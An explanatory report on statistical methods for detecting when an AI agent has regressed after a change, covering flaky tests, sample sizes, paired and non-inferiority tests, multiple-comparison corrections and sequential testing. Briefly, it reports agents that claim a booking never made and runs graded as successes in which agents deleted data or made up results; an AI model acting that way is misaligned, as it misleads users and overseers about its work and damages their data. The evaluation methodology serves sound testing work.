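# Detecting when an AI agent has got worse after a change to its prompt, tools, model or orchestration

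## What counts as a regression in an AI agent, and what can cause one

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. Companies use agents to sort support tickets and repair software, and they often rewrite an agent's instructions, add tools or switch to a newer model. In software engineering, a regression occurs when a change breaks something that used to work, and regression testing means rerunning old tests after each change. This is harder with agents because the same agent can succeed at a task and then fail at it without having been changed.

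Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a technical report on regression testing for agents, describes a "works Monday, fails Wednesday" scenario. A company uses an agent to route customer support tickets. On Monday, after the team has refined the agent's instructions, it routes 93% of tickets correctly. By Wednesday the model's provider has silently updated the model, and accuracy has fallen to 71%. No test catches the fall, and the team learns of it from a surge of complaints. Bhardwaj writes that this "is not hypothetical" but names no company and cites no incident, so the two percentages are illustrative. Providers' own incident reports are better evidence that such regressions happen.

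### What an agent consists of, and how to score it

Bhardwaj defines an agent as a combination of four parts. The prompt holds its instructions, persona and goals. The tools are the functions it may call. The model includes the version and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. The orchestration is the code around the model that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call and when the work stops. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls this code the agent harness and says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. An agent can therefore change when its prompt, tools or orchestration change, even if the model stays the same.

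A run is one complete attempt by the agent at one task. The trace is the record of the run's steps, tool calls and outputs, and the grader is the rule, program, person or model that marks the run as a success or a failure. A grader that checks only the trace can pass a failed run, because an agent may end with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the transcript, or trace, from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs and found that in some runs marked as successes, the agent had deleted data or made up a result.

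If the grader is a language model, its errors also affect the score. If an agent is right in 90% of runs, and the grader recognises 95% of right answers and never passes a wrong one, the score is 85.5%. A grader that recognised fewer right answers would lower the score further even if the agent hadn't changed, so a comparison between two versions needs to use the same grader for both.

A team wants to know the agent's success probability, which is the share of runs that would succeed if the same version ran indefinitely on the same mix of tasks. The team can observe only the pass rate over a finite number of runs, and that rate varies around the success probability.

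### Why one failed test proves so little

Ordinary regression testing assumes that a test either always passes or always fails as long as nobody modifies anything. Ziftci and Cavalcanti, two engineers at Google, stated this assumption in a 2020 paper. When it holds, one run is enough, because if a test passed before an edit and fails after it, the edit caused the failure.

Even ordinary software only partly meets the assumption. Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Google reported on its testing blog in 2016 that almost 16% of its tests had some flakiness, and that about 84% of the switches from pass to fail in its integration system involved a flaky test. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), a study of the OpenStack software projects, restates the second figure as five out of six such failures being false alarms. That claim is slightly stronger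 than Google's, since a flaky test can also fail because of a real bug.

Engineers treat a flaky test as a defect and try to get rid of it. When an agent is tested, the variation comes from the agent itself, so repairing the test can't remove it. A failure may therefore reflect a genuine defect, chance in sampling, a condition of the environment, or some mixture of these (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*).

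### A definition in terms of probability

For agents, then, the definition has to concern probabilities. Call the old version the baseline, with success probability p_b, and the new version the candidate, with success probability p_c. There is a regression when

p_c < p_b − δ

where δ is the smallest drop that matters, a number the team has to choose. With δ at five points and a baseline of 93%, a candidate at 90% does not count as a regression and a candidate at 71% plainly does. Statistics cannot supply δ. It depends on what a failed run costs.

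A team that compares two pass rates can report a regression when there is none, which is a false alarm, or miss a real one. The probability of a false alarm when there is no regression is the false alarm rate, α. The probability of detecting a regression of a given size is the power of the test. Bhardwaj uses a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 90%. At 5%, a team that checks twenty harmless changes should expect about one false alarm. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false alarms, but the team will then miss more real regressions unless it does more runs.

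The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the agent had not got worse. Suppose the ticket agent gets nine tickets out of ten right on Monday and seven out of ten on Wednesday. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two counts, gives a p-value of about 0.29, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in more than a quarter of such comparisons. For 93 out of 100 against 71 out of 100, the p-value is below 0.0001. Neither p-value is the probability that the agent has not got worse, and the 0.29 does not rule out a regression, because ten tickets a day are too few to tell.

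A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range. If the same set of runs were repeated many times and a 95% interval computed each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true success probability. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent passes 45 of 50 runs, and the interval is about 79% to 96%. With the same 90% pass rate over 200 runs, it narrows to roughly 85% to 93%.

Under Bhardwaj's decision rule, a team reports a regression only if the p-value is below α and the observed drop is at least δ. When the true drop is exactly δ, the rule misses it about half the time, because the observed drop is often smaller than δ however many runs the team does. A theorem in the paper wrongly states that the rule catches a true drop of δ with the full intended power. A team that must not miss a five-point drop has to set the threshold for the observed drop below five points.

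### Four explanations of a pass on Monday and a failure on Wednesday

The team or the provider may have changed something, the inputs or outside services may have changed, or nothing may have changed.

A team's own edit is the easiest cause of a regression to check, but the usual tests can miss its effect. In *Behavioral Testing for AI Agents* (2026), Andrew Donheiser of Red Hat describes a hypothetical update after which every unit test passes but the agent runs a web search each time a user types "Hello". Unit tests typically replace the model with canned responses, so they check the code around the model but not the model's choice of tool, which is what went wrong here.

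A provider can change the system behind a model name and address that the team keeps calling, which leaves the team no edit to review. Tests that run only when the team edits something will not catch this, so Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* recommends re-testing at regular intervals to detect silent degradation.

A change in the inputs can look like a regression. Suppose the ticket agent routes 95% of billing questions correctly and 60% of technical ones. If technical questions rise from 10% to 40% of tickets, overall accuracy drops from 91.5% to 81%, even though the agent handles each kind of ticket as well as before. This is not a regression under the definition above, which holds the mix of tasks fixed. Changes in outside services are a harder case. If a database that the agent queries starts returning its fields in a different format, the agent really does fail more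 often, but last month's version would too. The team can check this easily by running the old version again today. If it also does badly, the latest edit is probably not the cause.

An agent can also pass a task one day and fail it another when nothing has changed. Suppose it succeeds in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that it passes on Monday and fails on Wednesday is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. In ordinary software, a pass followed by a failure would indicate a fault. For a success probability p, the probability of this sequence is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 25%, when p is 50%, and falls to just under 5% when p is 95%.

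The 16% applies to a single task with a success probability of 80%, not to an average of 80% over many tasks. An agent that always passes eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two also averages 80%, but it never passes a task and then fails it. For that agent, a new failure on one of the eight would prove that something had changed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, stresses that a targeted repair is possible when failures stay on a fixed set of tasks, but not when they move around from run to run. It also reports that the same agent frequently gets different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Most teams should therefore expect some failures to move around, and need to measure how large this variation is.

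### Noise is not the cause of the drop

Bhardwaj calls non-determinism the root cause of the Monday and Wednesday problem, and includes under it the random sampling of words, variations in tool latency, effects of the context window and updates to the model's weights. Weight updates should be separated from random sampling because they can change the agent's success probability, as one does in the scenario, from 93% to 71%. Sampling only scatters results around a fixed probability. The update would harm even an agent with no randomness, which would start to get certain tickets wrong every time.

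Bhardwaj makes this distinction correctly elsewhere in the paper. The statistical tests assume that runs are independent and share one fixed success probability, and in discussing the tests' limits, Bhardwaj says that a model update partway through a test would violate this assumption.

Randomness makes the drop harder to see. The agent has a 7% chance of misrouting any given ticket before the update and a 29% chance after it, so a misrouted ticket is about four times as likely if the agent has regressed. One misrouted ticket is therefore some evidence of a regression, but a team that raised an alarm at every one would also have raised alarms on about 7% of tickets before the update.

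An agent's behaviour can change without getting worse. In Bhardwaj's experiment comparing ways of detecting change, the pass rate stayed at 100% for every model and scenario. The more sensitive method detected differences in the traces, such as the number of words or the pattern of steps. Such differences may be worth a look, but no regression took place in that experiment, and the paper has no measured case of its method catching one.

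### How small losses grow over many steps

Agents take many steps, so a loss too small to notice in one step can be large over a whole run. If a task needs N correct steps, and each is correct with probability p independently of the others, the run succeeds with probability p^N. A 30-step run succeeds 74% of the time at 99% per step and 55% of the time at 98%, so losing one percentage point per step lowers the run's success rate by nineteen points. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that at 99% per step, the run's success rate falls below one half at 69 steps; at 98%, it does so at 35.

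*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, presents this as the textbook picture and then lists departures from it. The clearest numbers are in *APIFlow-Bench*, for which Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks and also on each subtask alone. Multiplying the separate pass rates predicted 41.4% success on the 20-subtask chains, but the models achieved 74.4%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, since a chain's grader checks the last subtask and only those earlier results that later ones depend on. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, because a model that succeeds at the early subtasks in a given setting tends to succeed at the later ones, so failures are concentrated in fewer runs and more runs have none.

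Rahman and colleagues found that one wrong step makes the next step roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Agents repairing software often recovered because feedback from the environment exposed errors that their own reasoning had missed.

An agent can also regress by getting worse at recovering from errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate how much recovery matters with a simple model in which a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run with an error in it has a 5% chance of failing permanently at each step. If the agent never recovers, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, about 60% do. A change that only stopped the agent from noticing its errors, such as an orchestration edit that truncates error messages, could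 therefore reduce survival from 60% to 10% without changing the rate of new errors. Tests of single steps from a clean start would miss this regression.

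## How to tell whether a new version is worse than the old one

The simplest comparison runs the old version on n tasks and the new version on n others from the same mix, then compares the two pass rates. Write p̂_b and p̂_c for the pass rates of the baseline and the candidate, and p̂ for the pass rate of all 2n runs together. The usual test statistic is

z = (p̂_b − p̂_c) / √(2p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The denominator is the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how large a gap chance produces between two equally good versions. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the team reports a regression when z exceeds 1.645, because z goes that high in 5% of comparisons between equally good versions. The test is one-sided because only a fall counts as a regression. The ticket agent succeeded in 93 of 100 runs before the change and 71 of 100 after, so z is about 4.

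The test assumes that pass rates follow a bell curve, but with few runs they don't. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations with known success probabilities. At 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the bell curve contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If an agent passes 20 runs out of 20, such an interval is 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, is 84% to 100%. For comparing two small counts, Fisher's exact test keeps false alarms at or below the stated rate, but it is conservative, so it misses more regressions.

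### How many runs a comparison needs

The alarm threshold lies 1.645 standard errors above zero. To catch a true drop of δ with 90% probability, the team needs δ to lie another 1.282 standard errors above the threshold, so that only one result in ten falls short of it. Setting δ equal to the sum of those two distances and solving for n gives the number of runs per version:

n = (z_α + z_power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

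Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success probabilities, δ is the difference between them, z_α is 1.645 and z_power is 1.282.

| Old version | New version | Drop | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 71% | 22 points | 48 |
| 90% | 80% | 10 points | 215 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 points | 746 |
| 90% | 87% | 3 points | 1,933 |

About fifty runs would be enough to detect the collapse in the Monday and Wednesday story. Detecting a three-point drop takes nearly two thousand runs, because the formula divides by δ squared. The formula also assumes that the team fixes n beforehand and looks at the result only once.

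Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, and that checking 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. But the formula requires 215 runs per scenario to detect a drop from 90% to 80%, so testing the new version alone would cost more than twice as much. A team that suspects outside services have changed also has to pay for fresh runs of the old version.

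### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Because so many comparisons will have too few runs to be conclusive, Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. In the version for a single agent, the team sets a threshold for the success probability and computes a 95% interval from the runs. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, the result for an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs is inconclusive after 50 runs and after 100, and a narrow pass after 200. This is a sensible way to enforce a minimum standard, but it won't detect a regression that leaves the agent above the threshold. An agent that fell from 97% to 91% would still pass with enough runs.

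Under Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions, the new version fails if the p-value is below α and the observed drop is at least δ. It passes if the p-value is at or above α and the test had the intended power. Any other result is inconclusive. Requiring a drop of at least δ prevents a team from blocking a release over a drop that is real but trivial.

That condition is also why the rule misses so many true drops of δ. With a baseline of 90%, a δ of ten points and the 215 runs per version that the formula requires, an observed drop of a little under six points is statistically significant, but the rule requires a drop of at least ten for a fail. If the true drop is ten points, the verdict is a fail about 50% of the time, inconclusive about 40% and a pass about 10%. More runs would turn the passes into inconclusive verdicts, but the fail rate would stay at about 50%.

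The proof that the rule has full power contains an error in its last step. Bhardwaj correctly observes that the two conditions tend to hold together, which implies that both hold at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time. The proof then concludes that both hold at least 90% of the time, which is impossible because one of them holds only half the time. With 215 runs per version, the rule reaches 90% power only when the true drop is about 14.6 points. In exchange, it almost never raises a false alarm. Two versions that both succeed 90% of the time would show a ten-point gap in about three comparisons out of 10,000.

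### Testing against a margin

The rule uses δ both as the largest drop a team can tolerate and as the smallest drop it must not miss, but one number can't serve as both. If δ is 5 points, the rule should rarely raise an alarm for a true drop of 4.9 points and almost always raise one for a true drop of 5.1. But agents with those two drops produce almost the same results, so any rule that rarely raises an alarm for the first will rarely raise one for the second.

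A team therefore needs to choose a drop it can tolerate, m, and a larger drop it must catch, δ. To test whether the true drop exceeds m, it subtracts m from the observed drop and divides the result by the standard error. In the sample-size formula, (δ − m)² replaces δ². To tolerate a five-point drop and catch a fall from 90% to 80% with 90% power, the team needs 857 runs per version. If it sets m to zero, it needs only 215 runs per version, but a true drop of five points will set off the alarm nearly half the time. Whether that is a nuisance depends on what the team does after an alarm.

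The tests so far assume that the new version is no worse unless there is significant evidence that it is. A team that ships whenever it finds no significant difference will ship many regressions, because small tests often miss them. Suppose the old version passes 45 of 50 runs and the new one 41 of 50. The one-sided p-value is about 0.12, so the difference is not significant, but the results are also compatible with a drop of 19 percentage points. If the true pass rates were 90% and 80%, a test with 50 runs per version would miss the regression about 59% of the time.

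Medical statisticians ran into the same problem with new drugs that are cheaper or easier to take than the standard one and only need to work about as well. They use a non-inferiority test, which reverses the burden of proof. The hypothesis to knock down is that the new version is worse by δ or more:

H₀: p_b − p_c ≥ δ, against H₁: p_b − p_c < δ

The team ships only if the data reject H₀, which in practice means that the upper end of a confidence interval for the drop lies below δ. The European Medicines Agency recommends fixing the margin in the trial's protocol and then requiring the whole two-sided 95% interval to lie on the acceptable side of it, which amounts to a one-sided test at 2.5%. At that level, if both versions succeed 90% of the time, a team needs 757 runs of each to have a 90% chance of showing that the drop is below five percentage points.

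Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI systems. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that choose between actions, uses a two-point accuracy margin and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a review. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of agents that search for documents and verify what they find, set a two-point margin before the full experiment and showed on 2,911 questions that a cheaper agent stayed within it. One of the three question sets was nearly saturated, so its results hardly varied and the interval was narrower. *Stateful CARS* (2026) used a ten-point margin and only 15 tasks, from a benchmark of simulated customer service. Four of its six variants failed the test only because their intervals were wider than the margin, which the paper rightly describes as a lack of power and "not evidence of harm".

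The confidence interval for the drop also gives better verdicts than a p-value combined with a cut-off on the observed drop. If the upper end is below δ, the new version is good enough to ship. If the lower end is above zero, the new version is worse than the old one. Both can be true in a large test when the drop is real but small. If neither is true, the team needs more runs.

### Comparing the versions task by task

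Most teams run both versions on the same fixed evaluation suite, which allows a much more precise comparison. Suppose a suite has 200 tasks and each version runs once on each task.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 160 | 16 |
| Old version fails | 6 | 18 |

The old version passes 176 tasks, or 88%, and the new one passes 166, or 83%. The two versions get the same mark on 178 tasks, so those tasks give no evidence about which is better. The marks differ on the other 22, with 16 going against the new version and 6 in its favour. If the versions were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability that at least 16 of the 22 would then go against the new version, which is 0.026.

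This is an exact, one-sided form of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it to check whether a compressed or otherwise optimised language model has lost accuracy. They made it one-sided to catch more degradations. A two-sided test, which also detects improvements, would double the p-value here to 0.052, just above the conventional 5% cut-off. Treating the two sets of 200 runs as independent would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.08.

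Pairing helps because some tasks are easy for both versions and others hard for both, and this shared variation cancels when the team subtracts one version's mark from the other's on each task. In the example, pairing reduces the standard error of the drop from 3.5 points to 2.3. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for a model with about 50% accuracy and 10% flips, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

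The paired 95% interval for the drop in the example runs from about 0.5 to 9.5 points. So the new version is probably worse, but 200 tasks are too few to tell whether it is worse by more than five points.

The power of the paired test depends on the flip rate f, the share of tasks on which the versions disagree. The number of tasks needed is approximately

N = (z_α + z_power)² × f / δ²

With the example's 11% flip rate, a team needs 377 tasks to detect a five-point drop with 90% power, compared with 846 runs per version without pairing. With a 20% flip rate, it needs 686 tasks. At about 25%, the rate two unrelated agents with these pass rates would produce, pairing no longer helps. A higher flip rate makes a drop of a given size harder to detect because the extra flips must occur in nearly equal numbers in both directions, so they add only noise. A team therefore can't plan a paired test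 from its pass rate alone and has to estimate the flip rate from earlier runs.

Kübler and colleagues suggest removing tasks that are unlikely to flip, because unflipped tasks give no information about whether the new version is worse, and leaving them out saves the cost of running them. This suits their problem, since compression tends to change answers that were already uncertain. It is riskier for agents, because an edit that breaks a tool may make the agent fail tasks it used to pass every time, and the trimmed suite would no longer include those tasks.

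### Why repeated runs of one task are not new tasks

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next by chance, so teams often run each task several times. However, ten runs on each of 20 tasks give less information about the agent's success probability than one run on each of 200 tasks. If the 20 tasks happen to be easy, repeating them won't reveal it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a measured pass rate into two parts. One comes from the choice of tasks, since some are harder than others, and the other from the agent's inconsistency on a given task. With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average is

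variance = (between-task variance)/n + (within-task variance)/(nK)

Adding tasks reduces both the between-task and within-task parts of the average score's variance, but adding runs per task reduces only the within-task part. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the between-task variance is 1/12 and the within-task variance of a single run is 1/6. Running every task twice instead of once then cuts the total by a third, and running it six times cuts the total by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

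In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured between-task and within-task variance by running agents with web search up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps. Differences between questions accounted for 30% to 77% of the variance, depending on the model and difficulty level. They conclude from the formula that a team with a fixed budget should use as many tasks as it can and repeat them only when it has no more tasks to add. If between-task variance is five times within-task variance, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

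The same paper gives a standard error that treats every run as independent, which contradicts its own variance formula. For 10 tasks of evenly spread difficulty with 40 runs each, that standard error is 2.5 points, but the correct figure is 9.4. A team that used the smaller figure would often mistake noise for a regression.

To compare two versions with repeated runs, the team first computes each version's pass rate on each task. For task i, let d_i be the old version's pass rate minus the new version's. The estimated drop is the mean of the d_i, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks. Running each task more times reduces the standard error only by making each d_i less noisy.

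In such a comparison the advice to prefer new tasks loses much of its force. Task difficulty cancels in d_i, and the between-task part that remains is only the variation in how much the change affected each task. Miller gives the sample-size formula for this case:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_power)² × (ω² + σ_b²/K_b + σ_c²/K_c) / δ²

where ω² is the variance of the true per-task drop, σ_b² and σ_c² are the two versions' within-task variances, and K_b and K_c are the numbers of runs per task. The subscript α/2 makes it a two-sided test. Miller works an example with evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' success probabilities. An arithmetical slip puts ω² at 1/9 when the stated assumptions give 1/12. With the right value, 198 tasks and 80% power, going from one run per task to ten lowers the smallest detectable drop from 12.9 points to 6.8.

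If a change affects all tasks about equally, ω² is close to zero, and a tenth run of an old task is nearly as informative as a run of a new one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that within-task noise usually exceeded the between-task noise that remained after pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a comparison without pairing or repeated runs needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging over repeated runs reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

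When a change affects a few tasks severely, the team has to decide whether it is asking about the tasks in its suite or about the wider set of tasks they represent. Suppose a suite has 50 tasks, with ten runs of each version on each. On two of the tasks the success count falls from ten out of ten to none, and on the other 48 nothing changes. The mean drop is four points with a standard error of 2.8, and the p-value is about 0.08. The agent has clearly got worse on those two tasks, since chance would produce a reversal that complete on a given task about once in 185,000 comparisons. The 0.08 reflects uncertainty about how common such tasks are outside the suite. Wang points out that if only the specific questions in a test matter, within-task noise is the only noise to consider. This applies when the suite is a list of things the agent must never get wrong. If the suite is a sample of last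 month's tickets, the team also has to account for variation between tasks, though it should still investigate the two broken ones.

Different tasks can also be too much alike to count separately. Twenty tickets written from one template, or ten bugs in the same program, tend to pass or fail together. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard errors on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The remedy is to treat the group as the unit, either with a formula for clustered standard errors or by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random and recomputing the average. *Stateful CARS* used the second method because its 90 paired runs came from 15 tasks. The correction was small in that case. A larger problem with so few tasks was that two variants of the same configuration moved the score by 13 points in opposite directions. Software for these analyses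 includes *evalci* (2026), a Python library that uses decades-old methods for paired and clustered comparisons.

### Testing many scenarios at once

A suite often covers many scenarios, such as refunds, address changes and password resets, and a team will want to know which ones got worse. If the team runs 50 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Under Bhardwaj's rule for whole suites, one failed scenario fails the suite, so a harmless release would be likely to fail without a correction for the number of tests.

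The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides α by the number of tests, so with α = 0.05 each of 50 tests needs a p-value of 0.001 or less. The Holm correction, which Bhardwaj adopts, gives the same protection and misses fewer regressions. The team sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The scenarios before that one count as regressions. For example, if five scenarios have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.400, the thresholds are 0.0100, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.0250 and 0.0500. The first two p-values are below their thresholds and the third isn't, so the team reports two regressions. With Bonferroni's threshold of 0.01, it would have reported only the first. The Holm correction is valid even when the tests are related, for example because they all use the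 same baseline runs.

*The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) reports 18 comparisons between agents given libraries of written instructions for office tasks and the same agents without them. Five differences, all improvements, were significant at the 5% level, but only three remained significant after Bonferroni's correction, all from one model on one benchmark. The Holm correction would have kept the same three, because the next smallest p-value was 0.008, above Holm's threshold of 0.0033.

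A stricter threshold reduces a test's power. To catch a fall from 90% to 80% in one scenario at a p-value of 0.001, a team needs 478 runs per version instead of 215, and it needs them in every scenario. Starting with one test of the whole suite usually takes fewer runs. Kübler and colleagues describe three such tests. The pooled test adds up the flips from all scenarios as if they came from one large suite. The max drop test takes the scenario with the most striking fall and uses simulation to estimate how striking the worst fall among that many scenarios would be by chance. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values into one number, −2 times the sum of their logarithms, which has a known distribution if nothing has changed. In simulations, the pooled test did best when every scenario got slightly worse, and the max drop test did best when only one did. The pooled test can miss a regression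 in an agent if an edit breaks refunds but improves password resets, because the flips can cancel. A team that raises an alarm when any of the three tests does will catch more kinds of regression, but its false alarm rate can be up to three times α.

Requiring every scenario to pass its own non-inferiority test creates the opposite problem. If a harmless new version has a 90% chance of passing in each of 50 scenarios, its chance of passing in all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. Bhardwaj's suite passes only when every scenario does, so a large suite under that rule would be inconclusive for almost every good release. A team can avoid this by testing non-inferiority across the suite as a whole and checking individual scenarios only for large drops.

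### The probability that the new version is worse

A team usually wants to know the probability that the agent has got worse, which Bayesian analysis gives and a p-value doesn't. But Bayesian analysis needs a prior, which describes how plausible each success probability was before the runs.

The simplest prior treats every success probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After k successes in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). Bowyer and colleagues compare two models by drawing a few thousand random values from each one's distribution and counting how often one model's value exceeds the other's. The ticket agent got nine out of ten tickets right on Monday and seven out of ten on Wednesday, which gives an 84% probability that it has got worse and a 76% probability that it has got worse by more than five percentage points. The second probability is more useful,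 and it can't be obtained from a p-value. In Bhardwaj's Bayesian version of the three verdicts, the new version fails if the probability that the drop exceeds δ is above 95% and passes if it is below 10%, so this result is inconclusive.

The 76% may be too high because it relies on flat priors. Giving each version its own flat prior implies a 45% chance, before any runs, that the new version is worse by more than five points. Few teams believe that about a small edit to a prompt. If a team's records suggest that one edit in ten causes such a drop, reweighting the prior to match lowers the probability from the same twenty tickets to about 30%. With hundreds of runs, the prior would matter much less. Bowyer and colleagues prefer flat priors so that the data alone determine the error bars, and they note that the choice of an informative prior can look arbitrary. That is a good argument for using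 flat priors when publishing a benchmark result, but a team with records of its own past edits has less reason to ignore them.

The Bayesian approach can also handle the complications above. In simulations with related questions by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian model that included the grouping was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. They also provide a version for paired results. In the suite of 200 tasks, 16 results flipped against the new version and 6 flipped in its favour. A simple calculation on these flips, with a flat prior on the direction of a flip, gives a 98% probability that the new version is worse.

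These probabilities are not error rates, so a rule that blocks releases above 95% does not necessarily block 5% of harmless changes. The share it blocks depends on the prior, δ and the number of runs, and a team that cares about its false alarm rate has to work it out by simulation. The team can use the probabilities to decide whether to release a version by weighing the harm of each possible mistake. If shipping a regression is nine times as bad as holding back a harmless change, the team minimises its expected loss by holding back any version with more than a 10% probability of a regression. With the 30% from the reweighted prior, it would keep the old ticket agent in service and run more tickets through the new one.

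## How to test while results are still coming in

The sample-size formulas assume that a team fixes the number of runs beforehand and looks at the result once. In practice, agent runs finish over hours or days, every run costs money, and somebody checks the pass rates after each batch. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for auditing how models read price charts, notes that evaluations through paid interfaces routinely end early because of budget limits, interim results or the provider retiring the model. If the results influence when a team stops, an ordinary test no longer has its stated false alarm rate.

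### What repeated looks do to the false alarm rate

Suppose two versions are equally good, and a team tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs, stopping at the first significant result. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) puts the probability of a false alarm at 14%. The probability rises to 19% with ten tests and 37% with 100, and a team that never stops testing is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. This happens because each test is another opportunity for a large gap to appear by chance. Five independent tests would have a higher false alarm rate, 23%, because they would not share runs as successive tests do here.

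Pocock's figures apply to measurements that follow a bell curve. Repeated testing raises the false-positive rate less for pass/fail results, partly because the first few runs cannot reach significance whatever their outcomes. For a test after each of 100 pairs of observations, *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives a false-positive rate of 23% for pass/fail data and 37% for bell-curve data.

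The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold at every look. For five looks, Pocock's p-value threshold is 0.0158, which brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock uses as an example, tumours had shrunk by the fifth look in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on another. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a single test but was above the corrected threshold. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* also describes the O'Brien-Fleming correction, which requires much stronger evidence at early looks and leaves the last threshold almost unchanged. With three looks, z has to exceed 3.47 at the first, 2.45 at the second and 2.00 at the third, compared with 1.96 for a single two-sided test. This correction suits a team that wants to stop early only if the agent has got drastically worse.

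These corrections let a team stop early when it finds a difference, but not when the new version is fine. In the chapter's example with two looks, Pocock's design uses 22% fewer observations on average than a single test if the difference is real, and 8% more if there is none. If most of a team's edits are harmless, it will usually collect the extra 8%.

Rewriting a prompt until it passes the release test is also a form of repeated looking. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. The release procedure in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) ends the attempt after a failed check and keeps the old model, because a final check loses its guarantee if developers keep reusing it.

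Bayesian analysis only partly avoids this problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which presents software for ending language model evaluations early, relies on the principle that Bayesian conclusions do not depend on the stopping rule. This holds for the probabilities themselves if the prior is right. But with flat priors, a 95% probability that the new version is worse corresponds closely to a one-sided p-value of 5%, so a team that checks it after every batch and blocks the release once it passes 95% will raise extra false alarms in the same way. The software uses a much safer rule, stopping when its estimate is precise enough, whichever version looks better.

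### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test allows a look after every run and can stop early for either verdict. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced it for choosing between two specific hypotheses. Suppose a team wants to know whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%, with a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing the fall. It keeps a running score that starts at zero. After each run it adds the logarithm of a ratio, namely the probability of that result at 80% divided by its probability at 90%:

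success: ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118

failure: ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693

The team stops and reports no regression if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25, and stops and reports a regression if it rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = +2.89. At the upper boundary, the results are 18 times as probable for an agent that passes 80% of the time as for one that passes 90% of the time. Starting from the first result, 20 straight passes are enough to report no regression, and five straight failures are enough to report one. *ConSol* (2025) gives the same two boundaries, as ratios of 18 and 0.1053, when it applies Wald's test to the answers a language model samples for one question.

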